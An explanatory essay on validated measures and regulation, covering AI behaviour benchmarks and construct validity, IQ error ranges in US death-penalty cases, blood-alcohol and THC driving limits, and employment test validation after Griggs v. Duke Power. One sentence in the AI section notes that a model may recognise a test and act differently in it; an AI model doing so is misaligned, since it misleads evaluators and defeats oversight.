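# Validated Measures of AI Behaviour and Their Role in Regulation

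## What a validated measure is and what a rule can use it for

Governments have begun to write rules about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave, for instance whether a chatbot manipulates its users or favours one political side. In practice, enforcing such a rule requires some test of the system's behaviour. A test is a validated measure when there is evidence, beyond the scores themselves, that the scores reflect the property they are meant to measure. Many tests of AI behaviour have little such evidence, and people disagree about how far this should delay regulation.

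Gregory Serapio-García, a doctoral student at Cambridge and co-first author of a personality test for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), argues that the measure should come before the rule. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a December 2025 news item from St John's College, Cambridge, he said there is no point in setting up rules "if you don't know what you're measuring or enforcing". In the same item, he and his co-authors urgently called for regulation and offered their test as a tool for auditing models before release. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) takes a similar view of AI in medicine, driving and finance, where it describes oversight without robust measures as "haphazard at best".

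The opposing view is that duties, audits and liability can come first and agreed measures later. A law can oblige a developer to test its model, keep the results and let an outsider inspect them, without naming a test or a score. A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether a particular output injured a particular person, which doesn't require a general score for the model's character. There is also a precedent for making a rule before agreeing on a measure. In 2002, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the US Supreme Court forbade the execution of people with intellectual disabilities and left the states to work out who falls under the ban, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). But prisoners and states have disputed how to read an IQ score ever since, and Serapio-García could fairly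 cite that in support of his own view.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Agreeableness is the tendency to be kind, cooperative and slow to quarrel. People cannot see it directly, so they infer it from many observations, such as a colleague letting an insult pass or sharing the credit for a project. Psychologists call a property of this kind a construct, which *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines as a concept that nobody observes directly but that is thought to underlie a range of behaviours. A measurement instrument is a fixed procedure that turns observations into a score for a construct. The usual instrument for agreeableness is a questionnaire with items such as "I forgive people quickly", which the respondent rates from one to five.

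Agreeableness is a disposition, meaning something a person tends to show across situations (some papers and European Union documents say "propensity"). A capability is what someone can do when trying. A language model that writes a gracious apology on request has shown that it can, but it may not be gracious to a customer who swears at it. One good performance is fairly strong evidence of a capability, unless it was luck. To establish a disposition, the tester has to sample many situations that resemble the ones people care about.

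An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent scores as long as the thing measured has not changed. If the colleague scores as very agreeable on Monday and hostile on Thursday, and nothing has happened to her since Monday, the questionnaire is useless. Psychologists check reliability by testing the same people twice and by comparing results across raters or subsets of the questions. Language models can fail such checks in ways that people do not. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which just reversing the order of the questions could substantially change a model's answers.

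Reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a measure can give consistent scores without measuring the intended construct. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct they are said to measure, and psychologists use several kinds of evidence to support it. Convergent validity means that people who score high on one agreeableness questionnaire should also score high on another, and that friends who rate them should broadly agree. Discriminant validity means that the scores should correlate less with a different trait, such as extraversion, than with other measures of agreeableness. Without it, the questionnaire may be measuring general cheerfulness or a habit of ticking "agree". Criterion validity means that the scores are related to an outcome outside the questionnaire, such as how often the person quarrels at work over the following year. Serapio-García's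 example of a failure of criterion validity is a chatbot that describes itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire but acts aggressively when it carries out a task under the same prompts.

In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to check convergent and discriminant validity together, by measuring several traits with several methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this method to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one's makers said it measured, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently, which is weak convergent validity. Capability benchmarks showed weak discriminant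 validity, because benchmarks for one concept, such as reasoning, often agreed with benchmarks for another about as well as they agreed with each other. Sometimes benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks that shared a concept.

BBQ-accuracy, a score from a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias figure developers publish in recent commercial releases. A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks does not by itself show which one is flawed. Their makers may have defined bias in different but defensible ways, and because few benchmarks, if any, have been validated, there is no trusted one to check the others against.

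### From a vague concept to a score

Much of the trouble with measuring AI behaviour starts before anyone writes a test question. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from the social sciences a sequence of steps that a measurement should follow. It begins with a background concept, which is everything that people mean by a term. The researcher narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The researcher then builds an instrument, with its guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and applies it to a set of data to produce the measurements. The last step is to go back and check whether the scores, and the definition behind them, are valid.

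Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. At first this could mean any group and any kind of slight. A researcher might settle on women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then look to linguistics for the patterns that mark demeaning speech, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. An output's score is the total number of times these patterns occur in it. The researcher chooses who will do the counting only after these steps. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need the most training. If a colleague then points out that the list of patterns omits common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and training the annotators won't fix it.

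These steps help a regulator separate the question of what ought to count as demeaning from the easily confused question of whether the annotators have counted it correctly. Engineers have no special authority over the first question. Users, legislators and the groups concerned can all help answer it, provided that somebody has written the definition down. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) made an earlier version of this argument in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, where they observed that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the vague concept to the instrument. A regulator who uses a benchmark made that way also adopts its maker's unstated definition.

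*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Each article introduced or substantially modified a benchmark for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four articles in ten had a widely agreed definition. Evidence of construct validity was offered in 53.4% of the articles, though the reviewers counted even the authors' own suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

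The benchmarks closest to regulators' concerns were not notably clearer than the others. Alignment benchmarks, which test roughly how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values, often tried to measure contested concepts such as harmlessness. The percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample also ends in 2024 and covers conference papers, so the findings can't be extended to the tests that companies and government institutes run in private.

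Some of this is avoidable carelessness, but AI is hard to measure even with care. A developer can retrain a model between tests, so a changed score may come from a poor instrument or from a changed system. Testers cannot observe a trait such as honesty directly and have to infer it from the model's outputs. Perrier stresses that behaviour also depends on context, so conduct in one setting may not carry over to another, and a model may even recognise a test and act differently in it. Borrowing instruments from psychology does not solve these problems, because the signs of a construct in people may not indicate the same construct in machines. Wang and colleagues observe that fast processing is one sign of intelligence in humans, whereas among language models the small ones are typically the fastest.

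Perrier's proposed remedy is a formal measurement theory for AI, built from psychometrics, metrology (the science of physical standards) and the mathematics of scales. A central idea is that a numerical score is meaningful only if the things measured can be ordered in the same way as numbers. For agreeableness, this requires a function *f* such that *f*(A) ≥ *f*(B) exactly when model A is at least as agreeable as model B. No such function exists if the comparisons are circular. Suppose testers call one model more agreeable than another if it is gentler in at least two of three settings, which are talking with angry customers, talking with children and giving medical advice. A may then beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each in two of the three settings. A single score per model can't represent this result, so the testers would have to report a score for each setting. Perrier's paper sketches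 a research programme and does not supply an instrument that a regulator could use.

### Measurement error in the death penalty cases

Even a good instrument gives a score with some error in it. The simplest model treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores, across a population, that comes from differences in true scores. The remaining share, 1 minus the reliability, is error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), the usual figure for how widely scores spread around their mean, so taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and the score free of error:

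SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15. With a reliability of 0.97, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. A 95% range extends 1.96 SEMs, or about 5 points, on either side of the score, so the range for a score of 71 is about 66 to 76. Even a reliability of 0.90 gives an SEM of 4.7 and widens that range to about 62 to 80.

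Those five points became a constitutional issue in Florida. State law defined intellectual disability partly as performance two or more standard deviations below the mean on an IQ test, meaning a score of 70 or below. The Florida Supreme Court read this as a strict cut-off, so a prisoner who scored above 70 could not present school records, medical histories or testimony about how he coped with daily life. Freddie Lee Hall, on death row for a murder committed in 1978, presented a score of 71. His nine IQ evaluations over 40 years had produced scores from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court had excluded the two below 70 for evidentiary reasons.

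The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), struck down the cut-off by five votes to four. It accepted the IQ test but objected that Florida treated the score as final, although clinicians would consider other evidence, and as exact, although the people who design and interpret the tests read it as a range. For a score of 71, the Court gave the same range as above, 66 to 76. It held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present further evidence, including evidence of how well he adapts to everyday demands. The Court did not group states with a cut-off of 75 or higher with Florida, because Hall had not challenged those cut-offs, which already allow for the error. Psychologists had been publishing error ranges for IQ tests since at least 1944. Florida's rule was unconstitutional even though it used a long-studied measure, because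 the state's courts ignored what was known about the measure's precision.

*Hall* dealt with how to read one score. In *Moore v. Texas* the Court applied that ruling to a man whose six credited scores averaged 70.66, and again required the state court to consider his adaptive functioning because the lower end of the range reached 70. But the Court had never said how to combine several scores in general. It agreed to decide that question in *Hamm v. Smith*, then dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without answering it. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All are above Alabama's line of 70, though the psychologist who recorded the 72 testified that the true figure could be as low as 69. The lower federal courts had weighed the scores together with expert testimony and evidence about Smith's daily life and had found him intellectually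 disabled. The dismissal leaves that finding in place.

Justice Sotomayor, in a concurring opinion that Justice Jackson joined, explained that all the parties agreed there was no single formula. Alabama itself had suggested taking the median, the average, a composite, the overlap of the error ranges, or the highest score alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Alito complained in dissent that the Court had failed to give lower courts "workable rules". The choice of method can decide the outcome. The error range of Smith's lowest score extends below 70, but his average is 74.6. If each score carried an independent error of 2.6 points, the error of the average would be 2.6 ÷ √5, or about 1.2, and its 95% range would be roughly 72 to 77, entirely above 70.

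Averaging scores reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent. The Court had warned in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one that examiners administer in a consistently flawed way, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly, which averaging does not correct. This problem is more acute in tests of language models. Testers can ask a model the same question ten thousand times and nearly eliminate the random error, but any flaw in the question will remain.

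### Four uses of a measure in a rule

*Hall* changed how Florida could use an IQ score without changing the test. Florida had used the score as a threshold. Since the decision, a score of up to 75 triggers an inquiry into other evidence. A rule can also accept scores as evidence that somebody met a duty, or merely require their disclosure. How good a test has to be depends a great deal on how the rule uses its scores.

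A threshold rule, in which the legal effect depends on a measured number, places the most demands on a measure. Imagine a law that bars any chatbot with a score below 40 on an agreeableness scale. The test would need a fixed procedure, so that two laboratories get the same score from the same system, and a known margin of error near 40, where disputes will arise. It would also need evidence of criterion validity, showing that systems below 40 do treat their users worse. Because developers have a strong incentive to train their models for the test, the score must also remain valid despite such coaching. The legislature must specify in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt when the error range includes 40, and how to combine repeated tests, or it will face the same problem Alabama did. Serapio-García's objection applies fully to this kind of rule.

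A trigger can tolerate more error, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation. A regulator can accept moderate random error and set the threshold to include borderline cases, as a state does when it looks further at anyone who scores 75 or below. But the trigger must not systematically miss problems, because a system that does well on the screening test for the wrong reasons never reaches the second stage, and nobody finds out. The second stage also has to use a different kind of evidence, since running the same questionnaire again would repeat its flaws.

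Suppose instead that the law requires a developer to take reasonable care that its chatbot does not abuse people, and the developer offers test scores as evidence that it did. This is typical of a process rule, which requires steps such as testing, documentation or audit but sets no score to reach. Such a rule doesn't need an official test, because the developer chooses one and has to justify it for this system and these users. Wallach and colleagues argue that validity must be checked again in each new context, so a test that was valid for a customer-service assistant would have to be re-examined before anyone relied on it for a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers. The weakness of a process rule is that developers may choose whichever test makes their system look best. If a company offered a good BBQ-accuracy score as proof of low bias, the score might mostly reflect how well its model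 reasons. An auditor with the skill to notice this can make the duty effective before the field has agreed on a measure, but without such an auditor the duty becomes a paperwork exercise.

Disclosure is the least demanding use of a measure. The developer must describe exactly what it did and how uncertain the result is, and even a crude measure can inform readers who can see that it is crude. But most readers will want to compare companies' figures, which requires the companies to follow the same procedure. Published figures also tend to become standards without any legislature making them so. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this happens to benchmarks once developers, buyers and regulators use them to sort safe models from unsafe ones. One example is RealToxicityPrompts, which has become an accepted standard for toxic language despite many known limitations.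 Its scoring relies on an outside service, the Perspective API, which is about to close.

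## Alcohol limits for drivers, and the lack of an equivalent for cannabis

The first laws against drunk driving came before any practical way to measure drunkenness. New York passed one in 1910 and relied on the arresting officer for evidence. Voas and Fell recount in *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* (2011) that officers had to write down how the driver behaved and then testify that he had been "intoxicated" or "under the influence", terms with no precise definition. Minnesota banned drunk driving in 1911 but had no numerical standard until 1955, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *The History of 0.08 Percent Alcohol Concentration* (2003).

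The old laws against being drunk in charge of a vehicle could be used against drivers who were obviously drunk, but they were much less useful against those who had drunk enough to slow their reactions and could still speak clearly. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, a review of European experience, notes that the offence was hard to enforce and had little bearing on many drink-drivers, who were far from drunk.

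### Measuring alcohol in blood and breath

In 1918 the Swedish chemist Erik Widmark introduced a method that needed only a little blood from a finger or earlobe. *Review of Ethanol Intoxication Sensing Technologies and Techniques* describes the procedure. The analyst put the blood in a small glass cup inside a flask, let the alcohol diffuse out of it, and found the quantity by titration, which means adding a reagent until the reaction is complete. Widmark also worked out a formula for estimating blood alcohol concentration (BAC) from what a person had drunk:

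BAC (%) = A ÷ (10 × W × r) − β × t

Here A is the alcohol consumed in grams and W is body weight in kilograms. The distribution factor r reflects how much of the body the alcohol spreads through, which depends mainly on the body's water content. The elimination rate β is in percentage points per hour, and t is the number of hours since drinking began. The 10 converts grams per kilogram into a percentage. For a person of 80 kg with r = 0.68 who drinks 40 g of alcohol, roughly three American standard drinks, the first term is 40 ÷ 544, or about 0.074%. After two hours at an elimination rate of 0.015 points an hour, the body has eliminated 0.030 points, leaving about 0.044%.

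The formula assumes that the body absorbs the alcohol at once, spreads it evenly and removes it at a constant rate. Real bodies only approximate this, and both r and β vary between people. With r at 0.55, a common figure for women, the same drink at the same weight gives 0.091% instead of 0.074%. The effect of an error in β grows with time. If the true rate is 0.020% per hour and the expert assumes 0.015%, the estimate is off by 0.01 percentage points after two hours and by 0.04 after eight, which is half of the usual American limit. Courts still use such estimates because a blood sample is often taken hours after the crash, and the level at the time of the crash has to be calculated from it. *Theoretical and retrograde calculation of blood alcohol* warns that long intervals produce wide ranges.

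Breath was easier to collect at the roadside than blood. Alcohol passes from the blood into the air in the lungs in a fairly stable proportion, so a device can measure the alcohol in the breath and multiply to estimate the level in the blood. In the 1930s Rolla Harger of Indiana University built the Drunkometer, which tested breath that the driver blew into a rubber bag. According to Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness*, Dr A. T. Cameron called the apparatus "crude" and argued that the bag could not hold the breath sample, and defence lawyers regularly attacked its reliability. Harger replied in 1949 that his critics had not tested their own claims. The Drunkometer also needed recalibration whenever the police moved it. Indiana University credits Robert Borkenstein, once a lieutenant in the state police, with solving this problem in 1954 through his portable Breathalyzer.

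The multiplier is the weak point, because it differs between people and researchers have never fully agreed on its average. *The impact of total body water on breath alcohol calculations* traces a ratio of 2,000 to the Scandinavian scientists Liljestrand and Linde. Austria's limits of 0.5 per mille in blood and 0.25 mg per litre in breath imply the same ratio. Borkenstein's instrument used 2,100. The traditional limits in England and Wales, 80 mg per 100 ml of blood and 35 micrograms per 100 ml of breath, imply nearly 2,300. A breath reading of 0.35 mg per litre therefore corresponds to a BAC of 0.070% at a ratio of 2,000, but 0.080% at the ratio implied by the limits in England and Wales.

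A legislature can avoid much of this dispute by setting a separate limit for breath, so that prosecutors don't have to convert the reading. The remaining error has fairly simple remedies. Police calibrate the device against a sample of known concentration. They often use a handheld device only for screening and repeat the test on a better instrument at the station. In England and Wales the driver gives two breath specimens and the lower one counts, and police have traditionally brought charges only from 40 micrograms, although the limit is 35. The second specimen protects the driver from a chance high reading but not from a badly calibrated machine, because the calibration error affects both readings.

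### The first limits and the Grand Rapids study

Norway had a limit of 0.05% by 1936, according to Gizmodo, which draws on a history by Barron Lerner. The United States began more cautiously. Indiana adopted a limit of 0.15% in 1939, and by the 1950s many states had copied it on the advice of the American Medical Association, as *CDC Grand Rounds* recounts. Under this presumptive limit, a court presumed that a driver at 0.15% was impaired, but he could bring evidence that he was not. Little crash evidence supported the number, so it was sensible to set it high enough to leave out most doubtful cases and to let drivers challenge the presumption.

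Laboratory work already indicated that smaller amounts mattered. In 1958, after a symposium at Indiana University, Harger and five other experts gave the opinion that 0.05% would impair the driving of some people. But legislators can't work out from slower reactions in a laboratory how many more crashes to expect. To measure the increase in crashes, Borkenstein, by then a professor, led a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, from July 1962 to June 1963. *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) summarised and re-examined the results for Britain's Road Research Laboratory.

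Drinking and crashes are both more likely at certain hours and places, so comparing accident drivers with a sample of ordinary daytime drivers would have exaggerated the effect of alcohol. Borkenstein's team instead drew 2,000 accidents at random from the records of 27,000 earlier ones in the city. For each, the team planned to stop four drivers passing the same city block at the same hour and on the same day of the week, interview them and ask for a breath sample. More than 97% cooperated. The interviewers missed 2,764 of the 9,353 drivers who had accidents during the year, though these did not differ significantly from the others in age or sex. The team compared alcohol levels in 5,985 accident drivers and 7,590 controls.

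| Blood alcohol | Accident drivers | Control drivers | Relative accident rate | Relative rate, single-driver accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01% | 4,992 | 6,756 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01–0.049% | 406 | 589 | 0.93 | 1.28 |
| 0.05–0.079% | 132 | 132 | 1.35 | 3.94 |
| 0.08–0.109% | 132 | 69 | 2.59 | 9.04 |
| 0.11% and over | 323 | 44 | 9.93 | 64.96 |

The relative accident rate is the ratio of accident drivers to controls at one alcohol level, divided by the same ratio among sober drivers. For the top level it is (323 ÷ 44) ÷ (4,992 ÷ 6,756), or 9.9. Rates are higher for single-driver accidents because a collision between two cars usually includes a driver who did nothing wrong, which dilutes the effect. The figure of 65 is imprecise because it depends on only 44 control drivers, but it is hard to doubt that the rate is higher than among sober drivers. In the study's finer bands, the excess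 of accidents was statistically significant from 0.08% upwards.

Drivers with a blood alcohol level between 0.01% and 0.049% had slightly fewer accidents than sober drivers. Borkenstein's team suggested that either a little alcohol improves driving or people who stop at a little are better drivers. Allsop found a better explanation by grouping the drivers by how often they said they drank. Among sober drivers, those who drank daily had a far lower accident rate than those who drank once a year or less. But within each of the five groups, the accident rate was between 6% and 46% higher at 0.01–0.049% than when sober. Pooling the groups hid this increase because the safer, frequent drinkers made up a larger share of the low-alcohol drivers than of the sober ones. Most of the increases within groups were too small to rule out chance, and the study did not compare the same drivers with and without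 alcohol.

In *Grand Rapids Effects Revisited*, Krüger, Kazenwadel and Vollrath repeated Borkenstein's study in northern Bavaria, using a roadside survey and 1,968 drivers who had caused accidents in 1993. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.14–0.16% were about 25 times as likely as sober ones to cause an accident, close to Borkenstein's estimate for drivers at fault. A similar curve in another country thirty years later is good evidence that blood alcohol predicts harm. Krüger and colleagues also calculated that lowering Germany's limit from 0.08% to 0.05% could prevent at most about 4% of the accidents that alcohol causes, since most of those involved drivers well above 0.08%. Where to set the limit therefore still depends on a political judgement about whether that reduction justifies restricting everyone who has had two glasses of wine.

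### When the number became the offence

From the 1960s onwards, as the crash evidence accumulated, American states lowered their limits from 0.15% to 0.10%, and by 2004 all of them had adopted 0.08%. They also changed what the prosecutor has to prove. A reading above the limit had previously been evidence of intoxication. Under a per se ("by itself") law, driving above the limit is the offence, and the prosecutor needs no further evidence of impairment.

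Per se laws made the measurement problem much easier. Two drivers at 0.10% may be in different states, and *The enzymatic analysis of alcohol (ethanol) in serum and plasma* notes that people with a high tolerance may show no typical signs of intoxication even at high concentrations. Under a per se law, both drivers are still guilty. The law only requires that the device measures alcohol accurately and that risk rises with concentration across drivers in general. These are far easier to show than that a particular driver was impaired at the time.

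The limits appear to have saved lives, though states introduced other alcohol laws in the same period. Voas and Fell cite an analysis of the years 1982 to 2005 that attributed 44% of the fall in fatal crashes to five alcohol laws. Two were the per se limits of 0.10% and 0.08%, and the others included a minimum drinking age of 21 and immediate licence suspension. Studies cited in *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities* attribute a 5% to 16% reduction in alcohol-related deaths to lowering the limit from 0.10% to 0.08% alone.

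Enforcement still depends partly on officers' judgement. Australian police can stop drivers at random and test them all, but American police need grounds for suspicion before they can require a breath test. At checkpoints, where they rely on looking and talking, they miss about half of the drivers who are over the limit. In some states as many as 71% of arrested drivers refuse the evidential test and accept a suspended licence instead. The states have therefore kept their older laws on driving while intoxicated, and officers now use standard exercises, such as walking heel to toe and turning, to make their observations less subjective.

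Serapio-García's claim that rules are pointless without a measure fits only part of this history. New York and Minnesota passed their laws before they had an instrument, and those laws gave police a basis for stopping the worst cases. A limit of 0.08%, however, was impossible without a way to measure alcohol, and hard to justify as a conclusive test of guilt without studies like the one in Grand Rapids. Norway and Indiana set their first limits before that study, so legislators could choose a number without complete evidence, but Indiana at least chose a high one and let the driver contest it.

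### Cannabis

Cannabis also impairs driving, and laboratories can measure its main intoxicating ingredient, delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), in blood, but the concentration does not reliably indicate how impaired a driver is. *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety* reports a randomised trial in which regular users smoked as much as they liked of either a placebo or cannabis of differing strength, then drove in a simulator. The THC group drove worse than the placebo group and did not fully recover until four and a half hours after smoking. But blood THC was not related to how badly they drove, and some participants who had taken THC did not meet the criteria for impairment.

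The dose may still matter. The participants smoked until they felt the effect they wanted, so they ended up similarly impaired at different concentrations. One person given increasing doses might well drive worse, and *Cannabis, Impaired Driving, and Road Safety* cites laboratory, simulator and collision studies in which the effects increased with the dose or the level in the body. It also notes that far fewer studies have looked for this than for impairment as such. The trial is more relevant to a roadside limit, though, because drivers choose their own dose and police have to compare one stranger with another.

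THC moves quickly out of the blood into fatty tissue and then seeps back. *Cannabis and Driving* reports that some investigators have detected it in regular users up to a month after their last use. Blood THC can therefore be low in an occasional user who is still impaired and measurable in a daily user who is sober. With alcohol, a zero reading means the driver is sober, and a high one nearly always means a raised risk.

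The evidence from crash studies is correspondingly weak. *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes and Blood Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol* (2025) cites an American study of 3,000 crashes in which detectable THC did not raise the odds of crashing after adjustment for other factors. In a Canadian study, the increase was not statistically significant even above 5 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). Epidemiological work does give an odds ratio of 1.32, or 32% higher odds of a crash, but the article compares this with an odds ratio of 13 for alcohol and fatal crashes. Part of the gap may come from the measure itself. If many drivers who test positive smoked two days earlier and are sober, they will bring the group's average risk closer to normal, and the study will understate the danger of driving soon after smoking.

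Several legislatures have set numerical THC limits regardless. *Establishing legal limits for driving under the influence of marijuana* (Wong, Brady and Li, 2014) found that more jurisdictions were doing so because they had no standard way to assess impairment and because banning any trace of THC had drawbacks. *Indeterminacy of cannabis impairment and ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (∆9-THC) levels in blood and breath* reports that in early 2022 the limit was 5 ng/mL in Illinois, Montana and Washington and 2 ng/mL in Nevada and Ohio. It finds no scientific justification for such limits and warns of wrongful prosecutions. Colorado also used 5 ng/mL, but only as a permissible inference, meaning that a jury may conclude from the reading that the driver was impaired, and the defence may present evidence against that conclusion. This is close to Indiana's approach to alcohol in 1939, and it suits the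 evidence better than a conclusive limit does.

Germany, after partly legalising cannabis, raised its THC threshold from 1 to 3.5 ng/mL. It measures THC in serum, the liquid part of the blood, where the concentration is roughly twice that of whole blood, so the German limit is stricter than it looks next to the American ones. In *Cannabis in road traffic*, Ludwig, Küpper and colleagues (2025) have since examined 740 cases from 2020 and 2021 to see whether impairment clearly increases above a certain concentration. All of these drivers were already under suspicion when they gave blood. Without a comparison group of ordinary passing drivers, like the one in Grand Rapids, the sample cannot show how much crash risk rises at a given THC level.

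Most American states rely instead on proof that the drug impaired the person's driving. They therefore depend again on the testimony of police officers, who are better trained than they were in 1910. But *Cannabis and Driving* points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure impaired driving, so there is no accepted outcome against which to check a new test. Some researchers are working on breath tests for THC, which might show that a driver used cannabis within the last few hours. Such a test would exclude the daily user who last smoked on Saturday, but it would not show how impaired a driver was. A positive result could reasonably trigger a closer examination, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic conviction.

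## Hiring tests: a legal duty to show that a test is valid

American employment law lets employers choose how to test applicants, whether by a reasoning test, a typing test or an interview, and no statute sets a passing score. But if a test rejects one racial group or one sex at a much higher rate than another, the employer may have to produce evidence that the test measures something the job requires. The duty to validate therefore falls on the employer who wants to use the test, and it covers kinds of test invented after Congress passed the law.

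### Griggs v. Duke Power

The duty goes back to a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers there only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments reserved for whites. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which banned racial discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. The same day, the company began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests and hold a high school diploma. In September it let existing workers without a diploma transfer to better jobs if they passed two tests, the Wonderlic for general intelligence and the Bennett for mechanical understanding. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

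Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued the company. The Supreme Court's 1971 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives no pass rates for Duke Power's workers. It cites another case, in which 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Paretti (2025), in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, writes that white employees were almost ten times as likely to meet Duke Power's requirements, but that ratio seems to come from the other case. For the diploma requirement, the Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

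All eight justices who took part ruled against the company. They accepted that it had not meant to discriminate, but held that an employer may not use a requirement that shuts out Black workers unless it can show that the requirement has a "manifest relationship to the employment". Duke Power had never studied whether its tests predicted good work. A vice president testified only that the company thought the tests would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma requirement were doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion.

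The company pointed out that Title VII expressly allows a "professionally developed ability test". The Court replied that the Act protects such a test only if the employer does not use it to discriminate, and that Congress had meant tests to be related to the job. The Senate had rejected an earlier version of the clause after Senator Case objected that it would protect any professionally designed test, good or bad. Duke Power lost because it had no evidence linking the scores to the work. The Court did not decide whether the Wonderlic was a good measure of intelligence, but it wanted tests to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

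### The evidence an employer can offer

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), later set out what counts as evidence of validity in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets the conditions for an alternative. Without an adverse impact, the employer doesn't have to conduct a validity study. Employers who need a study can choose among criterion-related, content and construct validity.

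A criterion-related study compares test scores with job performance. A garage could give a mechanical reasoning test to 150 mechanics and check their scores against the number of repairs that customers bring back. The data must show that the test predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of the work. Under the Guidelines, a correlation is generally significant if chance would produce it less than one time in 20. The garage must also explain how it recorded the faulty repairs, report the averages and the spread of the scores, and disclose any statistical adjustment it made. A firm with a dozen mechanics has too few people for this, so under the Guidelines an employer first determines whether a study is technically feasible, and can rely on studies from elsewhere under certain conditions.

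Content validity suits tests that are a sample of the job. To defend a typing test for typists, the employer analyses what typists do and shows that the test represents an important part of it. Under the Guidelines, employers cannot use content validity to defend tests of general traits such as intelligence or personality. Ticking "I am always prepared" on a questionnaire is not part of the job, so the employer has to infer from the answer how the person will behave at work.

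For such traits, the only alternative to a criterion-related study is construct validity, which requires the employer to show that the scores reflect the trait and that the trait matters for the job. A warehouse that tests for conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and dependable, would need evidence that its questionnaire measures conscientiousness and that conscientious people do better warehouse work. The EEOC warned employers that this was an "extensive and arduous" effort involving a series of studies, some of them criterion-related.

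The evidence must also fit how the employer uses the score. A test may be good enough to screen out people who can't do the job but too imprecise to rank the rest. The Guidelines can therefore require stronger evidence for ranking if it has a greater adverse impact than screening. Under the Guidelines, employers should set pass marks in line with the proficiency normally expected of the workforce. Duke Power could hardly have justified its pass mark that way, since people who had never taken the tests were already doing the work. An employer also can't rely on the reputation of a test or its publisher to show that the test is valid.

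These requirements answer part of Serapio-García's objection that rules without a measure are pointless. The government could act without an agreed measure of a good employee, as long as there were accepted methods for checking a measure, which psychologists had already developed, and some party had a reason to pay for the check. The methods can change without a new law, because the Guidelines allow for new validation strategies as the profession accepts them.

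### The four-fifths rule

The agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference between groups is large enough to matter. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally regard a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. If 48 of 80 applicants in one group pass a test and 12 of 40 in another, the rates are 60% and 30%. The ratio is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, well below the threshold.

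The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. With 120 applicants, a gap of 30 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance. If 6 of 10 pass in one group and 3 of 10 in the other, the ratio is again 0.5, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The EEOC therefore may decide that a ratio below 0.8 is not adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or that a ratio above 0.8 is adverse impact when the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

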